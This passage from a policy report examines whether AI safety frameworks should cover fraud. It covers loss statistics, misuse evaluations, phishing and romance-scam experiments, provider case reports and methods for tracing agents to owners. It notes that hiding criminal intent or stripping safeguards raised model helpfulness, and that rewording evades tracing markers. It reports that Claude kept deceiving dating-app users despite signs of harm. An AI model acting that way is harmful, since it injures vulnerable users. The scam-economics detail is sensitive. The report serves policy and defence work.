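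One of Zhang's examples is a group of five criminals who want money. They have between $50,000 and $1 million, know little about their targets and expect a payoff within a week. Zhang would test whether a model speeds up their research on targets and lets them carry out attacks with less expertise. The example suggests that the tiers are not easy to apply consistently, because the group rents its infrastructure but Zhang puts the group in the tier for attackers who control their own.

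Zhang wrote the taxonomy mainly for developers of open-weight models, who would use it as follows:

1. The developer describes the attackers it is worried about in its framework, using all six attributes.
2. It designs tests to match, including the participants' skills, their budget, the equipment and the time allowed.
3. It tests the model and explains in the published model card how each test reflected the six attributes.
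4. An outside body reviews the profiles whenever they change and the tests whenever the developer releases a frontier model. It records both in a public registry.

The registry would date each profile before anyone knew the results, much as medical researchers register a trial before they run it. This would stop a company from deciding, after it saw a worrying result, that it had only been concerned about weaker attackers.

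But a profile describes only one attacker, not how many similar attackers there are or how much they steal in total. That omission matters less for a pathogen, where one group might be enough to cause a disaster, than for fraud, where the number of attackers is a large part of the threat.

### Frequency times severity

The expected harm from a threat is the number of times it is likely to happen multiplied by the average damage each time. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack that would cause $300 billion in damage has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $3 billion a year. Scammers who take $2,000 from each of 1.5 million people every year cause the same loss. A test that counts only single incidents above $1 billion is flawed because it includes the attack but counts the scams as zero.

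There are good reasons to worry more about the attack. It could kill people or overwhelm governments and banks, while the scams leave time to respond. Theft also moves money from victims to criminals rather than destroying it, though victims may lose their homes or their health as well. These reasons justify giving catastrophes extra weight, perhaps a lot, but not ignoring fraud entirely.

There is also more evidence about fraud, which produces millions of reports a year. The catastrophe in this example hasn't happened, so the 1% would have to come from expert judgment.

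### What the official figures count

US agencies publish several totals, and they measure different things.

People reported losing $15.9 billion to consumer fraud of all kinds, online or offline, in 2025, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law. The FTC received 3 million reports that year, up from 2.6 million in 2024, when reported losses were just over $12 billion.

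Many victims never report a fraud. Allowing for them, the FTC estimated that consumers might have lost as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Such estimates are very uncertain. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (Novak, 2026) gives the FTC's latest range for losses among Americans aged 60 and over as $13.5 billion to $119.5 billion for 2025.

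Victims of online fraud reported losing $17.7 billion in 2025 to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). They filed about 453,000 complaints, with an average loss of roughly $39,000 each. The total is larger than the FTC's total for all fraud, partly because the FBI includes businesses, which reported losing $3 billion to criminals who used compromised email accounts and similar tricks to obtain payments. Some victims may report to both agencies, so adding the two totals could count some losses twice.

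The FBI recorded 22,364 complaints of internet crime that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. The complaints cover every type of internet crime, including data breaches and harassment as well as fraud. A mention of AI doesn't establish that AI was used, and the FBI adds that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved.

The next table compares these totals with the $1 billion in California's law and with $200 billion, the lowest amount that could count as "hundreds of billions" under OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

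| What the total counts | Losses | Compared with $1 billion | Compared with $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All consumer fraud reported to the FTC, 2025 | $15.9 billion | 16 times as much | 8% |
| All consumer fraud, including unreported fraud, highest estimate for 2024 | $195.9 billion | 196 times as much | 98% |
| Online fraud reported to the FBI, 2025 | $17.7 billion | 18 times as much | 9% |
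| Internet crime with a reference to AI, reported to the FBI, 2025 | $893 million | 89% | 0.4% |

None of these totals would meet California's test, because none comes from a single incident. It would take about 25,600 average-sized online frauds to reach $1 billion.

OpenAI's test has no single-incident condition, but its dollar threshold is so high that fraud reaches it only on the most pessimistic assumptions. Even if AI had caused all the fraud in the highest US estimate for 2024, the losses would have been just under $200 billion. The total may have passed that amount in 2025, when the highest estimate for older Americans rose 47%. Worldwide losses would be larger.

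### Most of the money comes from large losses

A small share of victims can account for most of the money lost to fraud. In 2025, the 6% of older victims who reported losing $100,000 or more accounted for 70% of their age group's reported losses, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026). These 6,769 people lost an average of about $310,000 each. A company that wanted to prevent the most financial damage would therefore concentrate on long scams that take someone's life savings rather than on the far more numerous small ones.

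Large organizations also run such scams. Cryptocurrency investment scams, in which victims put money into fake trading platforms, cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, about two-fifths of all reported losses to online fraud. The FBI attributes them largely to criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to do the work. These enterprises have plenty of labor, so a model that writes messages may help them less than it helps a small ring, but it might let them work in more languages or with fewer captives.

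### What a fraud threshold might look like

The following draft puts fraud into the form of the companies' existing thresholds. All its figures are illustrative.

| Part | Draft fraud threshold |
|---|---|
| Actor | A criminal group without state backing whose only AI skill is writing prompts. The company tests two profiles: five people with $50,000, and a scam center with hundreds of workers. |
| Access | Ordinary accounts, a reseller or downloaded weights |
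| Capability | With the model, each member of the group can deceive at least five times as many people in a month as with the tools available in 2021. |
| Yearly harm | With models this capable, all such groups together would take at least $10 billion more a year from people in the United States than they could with 2021 tools. |
| Trigger | If the model has this capability and the company's best estimate of the yearly harm reaches $10 billion, the company must strengthen its safeguards before release and publish the estimate. It repeats the assessment every year. |

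The draft counts only the extra money that criminals make because of AI. If a ring would have stolen $5 million a year without a model and steals $8 million with one, the harm due to AI is $3 million a year. If 1,000 rings gained as much, the total would be $3 billion a year.

The harm estimate includes the effects of all models with the capability, not just the company's own. Otherwise, ten companies could each estimate that their model added $2 billion in harm, and none would reach the threshold, even though together they had added $20 billion. A company whose model lacks the capability would not have to do anything.

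The trigger calls for safeguards rather than a halt to development, which would be too drastic a response to fraud. To test for the capability, a company could recruit volunteers who know that some of the strangers writing to them will try to deceive them, then compare how often the deception succeeds with and without the model. An auditor could rerun part of the test, as Brundage and colleagues propose for the second of their four levels of audit. The volunteers would be more careful than real victims, but this would apply equally to both groups, so the comparison would still be useful.

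The yearly estimate is the weakest part of the draft. Suppose, again for illustration, that AI were responsible for 10% of fraud losses. That would be $1.8 billion using the FBI's total for online fraud, far below the threshold, but $19.6 billion using the highest estimate for all fraud, almost twice the threshold. Whether the estimate exceeds the threshold depends at least as much on how many victims never report as on what the model can do. A cautious company would therefore publish a range and say in advance which end would lead to action.

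### Totals are not losses caused by AI

Defenders of a narrow scope can object that none of the official totals measures the effect of AI, and the trend doesn't clearly point to AI either. According to the FBI, reported losses from internet crime rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that period. Losses then doubled to $20.9 billion by 2025, which is slower percentage growth than in the two years before chatbots became popular.

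The $893 million figure doesn't show how much loss AI added. It may miss scams whose victims didn't notice that they were talking to a machine, and it includes the whole loss from each reported scam, even if the scam would have worked without AI. The FBI records references to cryptocurrency in the same way, and those complaints account for $11.4 billion, but cryptocurrency didn't cause all of that crime.

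This objection is correct, and the totals are not evidence of what AI has done. They are still useful as an upper limit on the harm AI could have done so far, and for estimating what an increase would cost. If AI raised reported online fraud by 6%, the additional losses would exceed $1 billion a year. Companies already base their thresholds for biological weapons on tests and plausible scenarios, without any record of deaths caused by AI, and they could do the same for fraud.

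### A year is an arbitrary period

A single attack has a beginning and an end, but total losses from fraud depend on which crimes, countries and period are counted. Losses in complaints that mention AI came to less than $1 billion in 2025, but at the same rate they would pass $1 billion after about thirteen and a half months. Including other countries would also raise the total, as would combining romance scams with investment scams. The two often overlap, though the FBI assigns each complaint to only one type of crime. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold could choose a narrow category and a short period, while a campaigner who wanted to show that losses had crossed it could choose a broad category and a long period.

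The thresholds that companies and governments already use, such as OpenAI's and California's, are also arbitrary. The company or the law needs to fix the period, the territory and the types of crime before anyone runs a test. A year is a sensible period because the FTC and the FBI both publish annual figures.

But the objection does show that an aggregate threshold needs more rules than one based on a single incident, and companies can dispute every rule. The draft threshold would also be harder to enforce, because California would have to challenge a company's estimate of what thousands of criminals would have done without AI, instead of asking whether a particular theft exceeded $1 billion.

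### Would nearly every crime qualify?

Car thieves, drug dealers and shoplifters also do enormous damage in total, and some of them presumably use chatbots. If a large total were enough reason to cover a crime, frameworks would have to cover most of the criminal code, and the companies would be right to worry about spreading their attention too thin.

The draft avoids much of this by requiring a large increase in what criminals can do. A burglar who asks a chatbot for directions gains almost nothing over using a map, so burglary would be excluded no matter how much burglars steal. Brundage and colleagues' test, which requires a direct link to the company's conduct, would exclude more. In the rough data on references to AI, investment scams account for 71% of losses and no other type of crime accounts for more than 4%, which suggests that the list of covered crimes could be short.

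However, a threshold in dollars would exclude some crimes because their financial losses are small, even though much of their harm isn't financial. Extortion is the second most common crime in complaints that mention AI, but losses from extortion in those complaints came to only $2.9 million. In sextortion, a criminal threatens to publish sexual images of the victim, often to obtain money or more images. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025, over 11,000 of them from people under 20, who lost an average of about $115 each. A framework that covered sextortion would have to base its threshold on the number of victims as well as the money lost.

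## How much AI helps ordinary criminals

The draft fraud threshold depends on how many more people a criminal can deceive with a model than without one. Nobody seems to have measured this for a real scam ring, but there is some useful evidence on parts of the question. Commercial models mostly refuse to teach people fraud, and are much better at saving experienced scammers time. At least one network of fake dating apps already uses a model for most of its conversations.

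### The UK government's test

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, published *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen et al., 2026). The paper tested whether 14 language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, Meta and xAI would give useful help beyond what criminals could find on the web. Twelve had their normal safeguards, and the other two were fairly small open-weight models altered to remove them.

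Police and policy experts helped the researchers choose three crimes: romance scams, identity theft, and "CEO scams", in which a criminal impersonates an executive to get an employee to send money or information. For each crime, the researchers imagined a lone offender without technical skills, one with technical skills, and an organized group, which made nine scenarios in total.

Each test was a conversation with 12 prompts, because a criminal planning a fraud would probably ask more than one question. The prompts covered six stages: planning, researching targets, faking an identity, deceiving the victim, avoiding detection and expanding the operation. Each stage had two prompts, and the second asked for more detail. The user stated a criminal purpose in one version of each conversation and concealed it in another. The prompts stayed the same whatever the model answered, which made the models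 easier to compare, though a real criminal would adapt. With all the variations, the researchers ran 1,674 conversations and scored 20,088 answers.

Another model, GPT-4.1, scored each answer on two scales. Actionability measures whether the answer contains material a criminal could use, and information access measures whether it reduces the research the criminal has to do.

| Score | Actionability | Information access |
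|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal or no answer | Refusal or no answer |
| 2 | Generic information | About what a basic search would find |
| 3 | A tailored draft that still needs work | Organizes information faster than a person could |
| 4 | Material ready for immediate use | Detailed guidance, including how to fix problems |
| 5 | A tool that works with human oversight | New insights and details that are hard to find |
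| 6 | A tool that needs very little human direction | Predictions about future developments |

On actionability, 88.5% of the answers scored 1 or 2, and only 5.6% scored 4 or more. Scores for information access were higher, with 67.5% of the answers at 1 or 2 and 7.5% at 4 or more. Almost a third of the answers therefore saved some research, but few contained anything a criminal could use immediately.

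Safeguards mattered a lot. Of the two altered models' answers, 22.5% scored 4 or more for actionability, about four times the overall rate. Larger and newer models did not consistently score higher. Concealing the criminal purpose raised the average score by 0.86 points for actionability and 1.2 points for information access, but most answers were still of limited use. The offender's skill level made little difference.

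This is good evidence that a beginner who asks a mainstream chatbot to teach him fraud will get little useful help, at least if he makes little effort to get around its safeguards. It is weaker evidence about what the models can do, because a model that refuses gets the same low score as one that doesn't know the answer. OpenAI tests its tracked capabilities on a version of the model that almost never refuses, and a framework that covered fraud would need to do the same. This test came closest to that with its two altered models, and a leading model without safeguards might well score higher.

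Mai and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Experts judged what a web search would find, but no comparison group ran searches. The test covered only text, although much of the reported AI fraud involves fake images and video. It also predates current models, and the newest Claude model tested was Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

The most important limit for a fraud threshold is that the researchers measured advice, and an experienced scam ring needs labor more than advice.

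### Experiments with people

Other researchers have tested whether AI-written messages deceive people. Two recent experiments used phishing emails, which try to trick the recipient into clicking a link or giving away a password.

For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to about 7,700 people at a university as part of its security training. Some received a generic message, while others received one that AI had tailored to them using public information it found by searching for their email address. The researchers also wrote tailored messages by hand for a random group.

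*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with 101 people, recruited mainly through universities.

| Type of email | Clicked, Czybik and colleagues | Clicked, Heiding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 3.9% | 12% |
| Tailored by AI | 10.0% | 54% |
| Tailored by people | 24.2% | 54% |
| Tailored by AI with human help | Not tested | 56% |

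Both experiments found that tailored messages work much better than generic ones. Czybik and colleagues also found that generic emails did no better when AI wrote them, so fluent writing alone added little, at least for these recipients. AI's advantage was that it could tailor each message for about three cents.

The experiments disagree about whether AI does this as well as a person. The larger one, by Czybik and colleagues, is probably a better guide to how people respond to ordinary email. Heiding and colleagues had only about 25 people in each group, and their volunteers had signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails", which may have made them readier to click. But Heiding and colleagues used commercial models, while Czybik and colleagues used only open-weight models on their own computers and described their result as a lower bound.

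Romance scams depend on weeks of conversation rather than a single click. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had 22 volunteers text with two partners for seven days. The volunteers believed both partners were human, but one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI, and one described it as "a very good listener".

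The difference is large, but the experiment was small and the comparison was not quite fair. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, whereas real scammers have months of practice. The humans also suggested a puzzle game app, while the AI suggested a productivity app. And installing an app is a much smaller step than handing over your savings. The experiment still shows that a 2025 model could keep up a convincing friendship for a week, which is the part of a romance scam that takes the most work.

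### What criminals do with AI

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. They found little evidence that AI had made it easier for beginners to get into cybercrime. Beginners mostly preferred ready-made tools to writing code with a chatbot, and they valued learning from other people on the forums. More skilled criminals used AI for routine programming, much as other programmers do.

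AI mainly affected crimes that were already highly automated, such as manipulating search results, running social media bots and some romance scams. Hughes and colleagues also found signs that the safeguards on commercial models were working. Their study is the best evidence against the idea that chatbots are turning large numbers of ordinary people into cybercriminals, but it did not cover organized crime groups, which run many of the largest scams.

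Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level workers whom traffickers had forced or deceived into the job. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust, largely by following scripts. Senior staff then took over to get the money.

From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 people they interviewed in that period reported using ChatGPT every day, mainly to improve their writing, translate messages and draft replies. Nobody described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said this was because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model.

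Forum criminals and scam compounds mostly used AI to do familiar work faster. That may be changing, because some cases AI companies found in 2026 involved far more automation.

### Cases that AI companies have found

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* described a criminal who used Claude's coding agent for extortion. The attacker stole data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers and emergency services, and demanded ransoms ranging from about $75,000 to more than $500,000, according to Particle News' *Anthropic Details AI-Driven Extortion Spree as It Tightens Safeguards on Claude*. Claude helped break into the networks and chose which data to take. It also analyzed the victims' finances to decide how much to demand and wrote the ransom notes, according to a passage that security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *Generative AI as a Cybercrime Assistant*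 (2025). Anthropic banned the accounts and built a classifier to detect similar activity.

A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described larger operations, including a network of more than 20 dating apps run by a studio in China. The apps advertised real people, but Claude operated about three-quarters of the profiles. Users paid to keep chatting. Over two weeks in April 2026, the studio used more than 4,700 invented personas to send about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users. It paid real people to do what Claude could not, such as live video calls.

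That is about 170,000 messages a day. If one worker could send 1,000 messages a day, the studio would have needed about 170 people working every day to send that many. The case also shows why safeguards can miss a scam. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed that the studio was deceiving users about who they were paying to talk to. A few times, Claude noticed signs of harm, such as a seriously ill user, but stayed in its role.

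Anthropic does not explain what first led it to the studio. It says its general checks for account abuse often catch accounts like these, which came mostly through resellers.

The same publication describes several extortionists who probably belonged to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it. They used Claude to understand unfamiliar systems, find valuable data and write programs to extract it. In one theft, attackers took login data for more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. Another extortionist tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data.

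Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", which seems to contradict Hughes and colleagues' finding that beginners got little out of AI. Timing may explain part of this, since many of Anthropic's cases are more recent and agents have improved quickly. Selection explains the other part, because Anthropic described the criminals who made unusually good use of Claude, while forum posts also include people who tried AI and gave up. Some of the extortionists were hardly beginners either, including one who ran a system that searched 1.8 million mobile apps for passwords and keys.

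*Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published on 31 July, describes OpenAI's most recent scam case, a network in Cambodia that ran romance, investment and gambling scams and also posed as the police. The network used ChatGPT to write and translate messages, help create fake identities, and produce images of forged documents. Some users also used it for office work, such as keeping records of workers' debts and fines. OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp.

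The scam network may have contacted hundreds of people. Its members wrote about victims who lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this and does not know the total. The scammers mostly used AI for translation and administration. This helped them, but it would probably score poorly on a test of criminal advice.

### Why these cases don't give a rate

These investigations show that criminals use AI and how they use it, but they can't show how common this is. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. If its next publication has twice as many cases, fraud may have doubled, or Anthropic may have more users, better detection or more staff writing about what they find.

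A company also sees only part of a crime. The dating studio used several companies' models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that criminals may use different models at different stages. Scammers who download an open-weight model don't appear in any company's records. A company also can't observe what a criminal would have done without AI. The Cambodian network might have hired translators or targeted only victims who spoke its workers' languages.

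OpenAI said in October 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as criminals use it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. This is the closest thing to a rate. AI also protects people from fraud, which is encouraging, but the ratio is a poor measure of harm. Any scams OpenAI missed would lower it, and one person checking a suspicious text is not equivalent to one scammer writing to a thousand people.

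### The profit from one target

A simple sum shows how AI could increase fraud without teaching anyone anything new:

**profit per target = (chance of success × loss) − cost of contact**

Suppose a scam ring succeeds with one target in 1,000, takes $2,000 from each victim, and spends $1.50 on labor per target. It takes an average of $2 per target and keeps 50 cents after costs. The next table changes one number at a time. All the figures are illustrative.

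| Change | Chance of success | Loss | Cost of contact | Profit per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | $2,000 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| More persuasive messages | 0.2% | $2,000 | $1.50 | $2.50 |
| Larger thefts | 0.1% | $3,000 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Cheaper contact | 0.1% | $2,000 | $0.10 | $1.90 |

With a fixed budget, the ring can gain more from cheaper messages than from more persuasive ones, even though persuasion raises profit per target the most. If it has $15,000 a month to spend, it can contact 10,000 people at $1.50 each, which produces 10 victims. Doubling its success rate gives it 20 victims. Cutting the cost to 10 cents per person lets it contact 150,000 people, which produces 150 victims at the original success rate and raises its monthly profit from $5,000 to $285,000.

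A test based on the information a model provides would miss this, because the ring asks only for a large number of friendly messages, which contain no secrets and teach it no new techniques. The draft threshold would catch it, because each member of the ring could now deceive 15 times as many people.

Cheaper contact also makes poorer people profitable targets. With the same chance of success, someone with only $500 to lose is worth 50 cents to the ring on average, so it would lose money contacting her at $1.50 but make money at 10 cents. Gressel and colleagues found that scammers currently drop people who have little money or reply too rarely, because building trust takes so much work. If a model did that work, scammers would have less reason to drop them.

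AI can be more profitable than a person even when it is worse at deceiving people. If one click in 100 leads to a $500 loss, each click is worth $5 on average. At the click rates from Czybik and colleagues, an email tailored by a person then earns an average of $1.21. If it takes $1 of someone's time to write, the profit is 21 cents. An email tailored by AI earns only 50 cents but costs three cents, so the profit is 47 cents.

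Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. Such multiples can mislead, because if a scam was barely breaking even, a small saving can multiply its profit many times. In the example above, the ring's monthly profit grew 57-fold while its number of victims grew 15-fold. A framework should count victims and their losses, since these measure the harm.

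The calculation also leaves out limits on a ring's growth. As more scam messages arrive, people become more suspicious and banks improve their checks. The ring also has to launder the money it steals. If it can launder only $60,000 a month, it has to stop at 30 victims a month, however many people it can message. That would be three times as many as before, but still below the draft threshold. Hughes and colleagues also describe moving money and managing customers as important barriers to growth in cybercrime.

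### The evidence a fraud threshold would need

The existing evidence justifies testing models for fraud, because the gains from automation are plausible and some businesses, such as the dating studio, already exploit them. It doesn't yet justify a confident estimate of the losses. To base release decisions on fraud, a company would need three kinds of better evidence.

Measuring how much AI helps ordinary criminals would first require a baseline without AI. The draft threshold's experiment with volunteers could supply one if the company gave every team the same scam script, budget and month to work in. One group of teams would use the model without its safeguards, a second would use the version customers get, and a third would have only the tools of 2021. The difference between the first and third groups' results would measure what the model can do, and the difference between the first and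 second would measure how much the safeguards prevent. The AI Security Institute's test could not separate the effect of safeguards from a lack of ability in the model. The teams should include people with sales or call-center experience, because an experiment with beginners would mostly measure how much they learn from the model.

Field measures are also necessary because volunteers in an experiment don't have their savings at stake. A university could repeat a phishing exercise every year with the newest models. Researchers could keep following criminal forums and ask people who leave scam compounds how many victims each worker handled. Police and banks could compare losses from frauds that depend on long conversations with losses from those that don't, such as check theft. If losses from conversation-based frauds grew 40% in a year and losses from the others grew 10%, the difference would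 suggest that AI was helping criminals, though changes in policing or cryptocurrency could also explain it.

The third kind of evidence is the rate of misuse. Companies could review a random sample of accounts, while protecting users' privacy, and publish how many they checked and how many scammers they found. They should also test how often their reviewers miss a scam, for example by adding known cases to the sample.

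The sample has to be very large because scammers are a tiny share of users. If a company checked 100,000 accounts and found no scammers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000 by the usual statistical rule. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users in late 2025, according to Heiding and colleagues, so that rate would mean about 24,000 scammers. The company would also need to estimate how many people each scammer contacts, since one account at the dating studio could do more harm than hundreds of unskilled scammers.

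Supporters of a fraud threshold should also say in advance what would change their minds. The draft threshold uses two figures, a fivefold increase in victims and $10 billion a year in added losses. Companies could reasonably drop fraud from their frameworks and leave it to their usage policies if new models kept falling well short of these figures and frauds that depend on conversation grew no faster than other frauds. Refusals by a model with safeguards should not count as evidence against including fraud.

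The case would also be weaker if a fraud ring did just as well with an old open-weight model as with the newest commercial one. Strengthening the new model's safeguards would then protect few people, even if AI-assisted fraud turned out to be enormous. To test this, a company should add a fourth group of teams to its experiment and give them the previous year's best open-weight model. Czybik and colleagues more than doubled the click rate in their experiment using only models that anyone can download, which suggests that the gap between open-weight and commercial models might be small for phishing.

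## Whether misuse can be traced to a provider and a customer

A fraud ring that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids a commercial provider's safeguards and record-keeping. The provider's records are often the only link between a harmful message and the account that produced it. Investigators can easily lose that link even when the ring uses a hosted model.

### From a scam message to a person

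Suppose a woman loses her savings to a romance scammer who used a hosted chatbot to write to her. To trace the scam through the chatbot, investigators have to do five things:

1. Collect the evidence at her end. She has the messages, the times they arrived and the details of the bank account she paid. The dating app has the scammer's login records.
2. Identify the provider. An ordinary message does not show which company's model wrote it, so investigators may have to ask several companies.
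3. Find the conversation in the provider's logs. The provider needs something to search for, such as an unusual sentence and the time she received it.
4. Find the account. Providers generally record which account made each request, so this is simple if the logs still exist.
5. Identify the person. The account may have a name, a payment card and a phone number attached, which police can check against bank and phone records.

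*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) says misuse is hard to trace because the evidence is split. The victim sees what the scammer did but not the account behind it, while the provider can see the account but may not know that anyone has been harmed. Investigators can already link the scam to the account in individual cases by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders. But each case takes a separate investigation across several organizations, which is too slow if automated agents produce thousands of cases.

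Once a provider has located the conversation, it can find the account without outside help. The other steps depend on cooperation. The victim has to report the crime and keep the messages, the dating app has to share its records, and the provider has to have kept its logs and be willing to search them. A bank or phone company, perhaps in another country, then has to respond to police requests. OpenAI's investigation of the Cambodian scam network, for example, began with a tip from WhatsApp.

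Police may also catch a scammer by tracing payments, without learning which model he used. That stops the scammer, but the provider doesn't learn how its model helped him.

### Where the trail ends

Five situations can break the chain, each at a different point.

| Situation | What investigators cannot establish | What they may still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | The person: the account belongs to somebody else | The provider, the account and where the thief connected from |
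| Unauthorized resale | The customer: the provider sees only the reseller's account | The provider and the reseller |
| A service that misstates its model | The provider: investigators ask the wrong company | The service, and possibly the real model |
| An open-weight model run privately | The account: no outside company has logs | Possibly the model, but not who ran it |
| A distilled copy | Any link through the original developer, which has no record of the copy's use | The company that hosts the copy, if there is one |

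Exposed API keys, the codes that let a program use someone's account with an online service, seem to be plentiful. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) reports finding 1,748 valid keys on the web for 14 popular services. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) counted 572 strings that looked like API keys, from 101 agents on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. At least one was in Anthropic's format.

Neither figure measures crime. The 14 services were not necessarily AI providers. In discussing a similar count, *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) warns that detecting a leaked key does not show that the key worked or that anyone exploited it.

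The evidence on unauthorized resale is better, at least for researchers' use of it. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined papers from two 2024 conferences and found 92 projects that used language models through an API. Of these, 21 (23%) used at least one unofficial reseller. A wider search found 17 such services in 187 papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17, and four services have since closed. Police who traced a scam to one of these services might be unable to find its operator.

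Some intermediaries are much more open. OpenRouter passes requests to many providers and discloses where they go. *KeyPooling* (2026) estimates that OpenRouter handled about 2% of the world's language-model traffic in May 2026.

Some resellers may also supply a different model from the one they advertise. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 services that sold access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, comparing each service's answers to knowledge questions with the official model's. Seven of the ten cheap services gave noticeably different answers from the official version of at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more.

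A difference does not prove substitution, because a service can also change a model's answers by changing its instructions or settings. When Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of service and model had switched between suspicious and normal. Zhang and colleagues used a different method to check the identity of 24 model offerings from three resellers, and 11 failed.

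A reseller that substitutes one model for another can send investigators to the wrong company. If a scammer's records list Claude but his reseller gave him another company's model, Anthropic could search its logs thoroughly and find nothing.

Private use of open-weight models is much harder to count. Many people use these models through hosting companies, which have customer accounts like any other provider, so misuse can still be traced to a customer. When people run the model themselves, there is no provider or customer account to trace it to.

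There is no good count of crimes involving distilled copies. Anthropic's February figure of 16 million exchanges measures how much three companies copied, not how often criminals use the resulting models.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect the victim's evidence with the provider's logs. It is designed for AI agents that are still active:

1. An authorized investigator, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive marker in something the agent will read, such as a reply in a conversation.
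2. The investigator records when the agent read it.
3. The investigator gives the marker and a narrow time window to each participating provider.
4. Each provider searches the requests it received in that window and ranks the sessions that match.
5. The provider reviews the matches. It can then suspend an account or give its owner's details to the police through the usual legal process.

If the agent's owner is not trying to hide, a unique reference number is enough to trace the agent. The provider finds the number with a simple text search. In the tests, this worked every time the number reached the model.

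A criminal might use software that rewords everything before the model sees it, which could destroy the number used as a marker. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested markers made of several ordinary traits, such as the caller's mood and the topic of conversation. A secret combination of these common traits is unusual within a short period. The agent also needs this information to respond sensibly, so removing it makes the agent worse at its job.

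The next table shows how often this method found the right session when investigators used five traits. For conversations, a session counted as a match if the provider's software detected at least three of the five traits. The other two tests required at least four.

| Test | Found, with no evasion | Found, after general rewording | Found, after rewording by someone who knew the possible traits | Unmarked sessions that matched by mistake |
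|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The method does worst against an informed opponent in conversations, which is the form scams take. Using more traits helps. With nine traits, rewording by an informed opponent reduced the share found only from 100% to 84.7%, and it also removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages, which would probably make a scammer less convincing.

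Even a low rate of false matches can produce many of them. If 10,000 conversations are active at a provider during the time window, a 1.5% rate means that about 150 innocent conversations would match along with the scammer's. In a stricter setting that required six of nine traits to match, the rate fell to 0.2%, or about 20 innocent conversations, but the method found only 79% of the marked conversations.

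An investigator could repeat the search with new traits and look for accounts that matched both times. If the errors were independent, false matches would almost disappear, but the chance of finding the right account twice would be only about 62%.

These tests used synthetic conversations on everyday subjects, so the rates for real scams could be quite different. The method is also less suited to a scam that has already ended. A provider might still find an unusual sentence from the victim's messages in its logs, but only if it had kept them and the scammer had given her messages to the model. The search would fail if the scammer had asked a chatbot for only an opening line and written the rest himself.

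A successful search identifies an account, but the account may be stolen or belong to a reseller. Chocron and colleagues exclude models that run entirely on the operator's own computers, because these have no provider to search. They also assume the provider is honest and keeps suitable logs.

### Marks in an agent's records

A reseller can edit the records that would show where its service comes from, and it has a reason to if it sells another company's agent as its own. *TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a watermark for the log of an agent's actions. The watermark is a hidden pattern that someone with a secret key can detect.

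They use two patterns. One affects which action the agent chooses, without changing how likely it is to choose each one. The other varies the number of log entries per decision by sometimes adding a harmless extra one. Each decision has a one-in-two chance of fitting this second pattern by accident, so the chance of 30 in a row fitting by accident is about one in a billion.

Gao and colleagues tested the watermark on short tasks that used software tools and on longer household tasks in a text-based simulation. They set the detector to wrongly identify 1% of the comparison logs. At that setting, it recognized 87% to 94% of single long logs from the agent's choices, and 85% or 86% from the number of entries. A single short log did not provide enough evidence, but with ten short logs the detector identified the agent every time from the entry pattern.

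The two patterns protect against different kinds of tampering:

- After the researchers deleted 70% of the entries that recorded what the agent observed, the pattern of choices still identified the agent in at least 93% of tests.
- Rewriting the entries had no effect on the pattern in their number.
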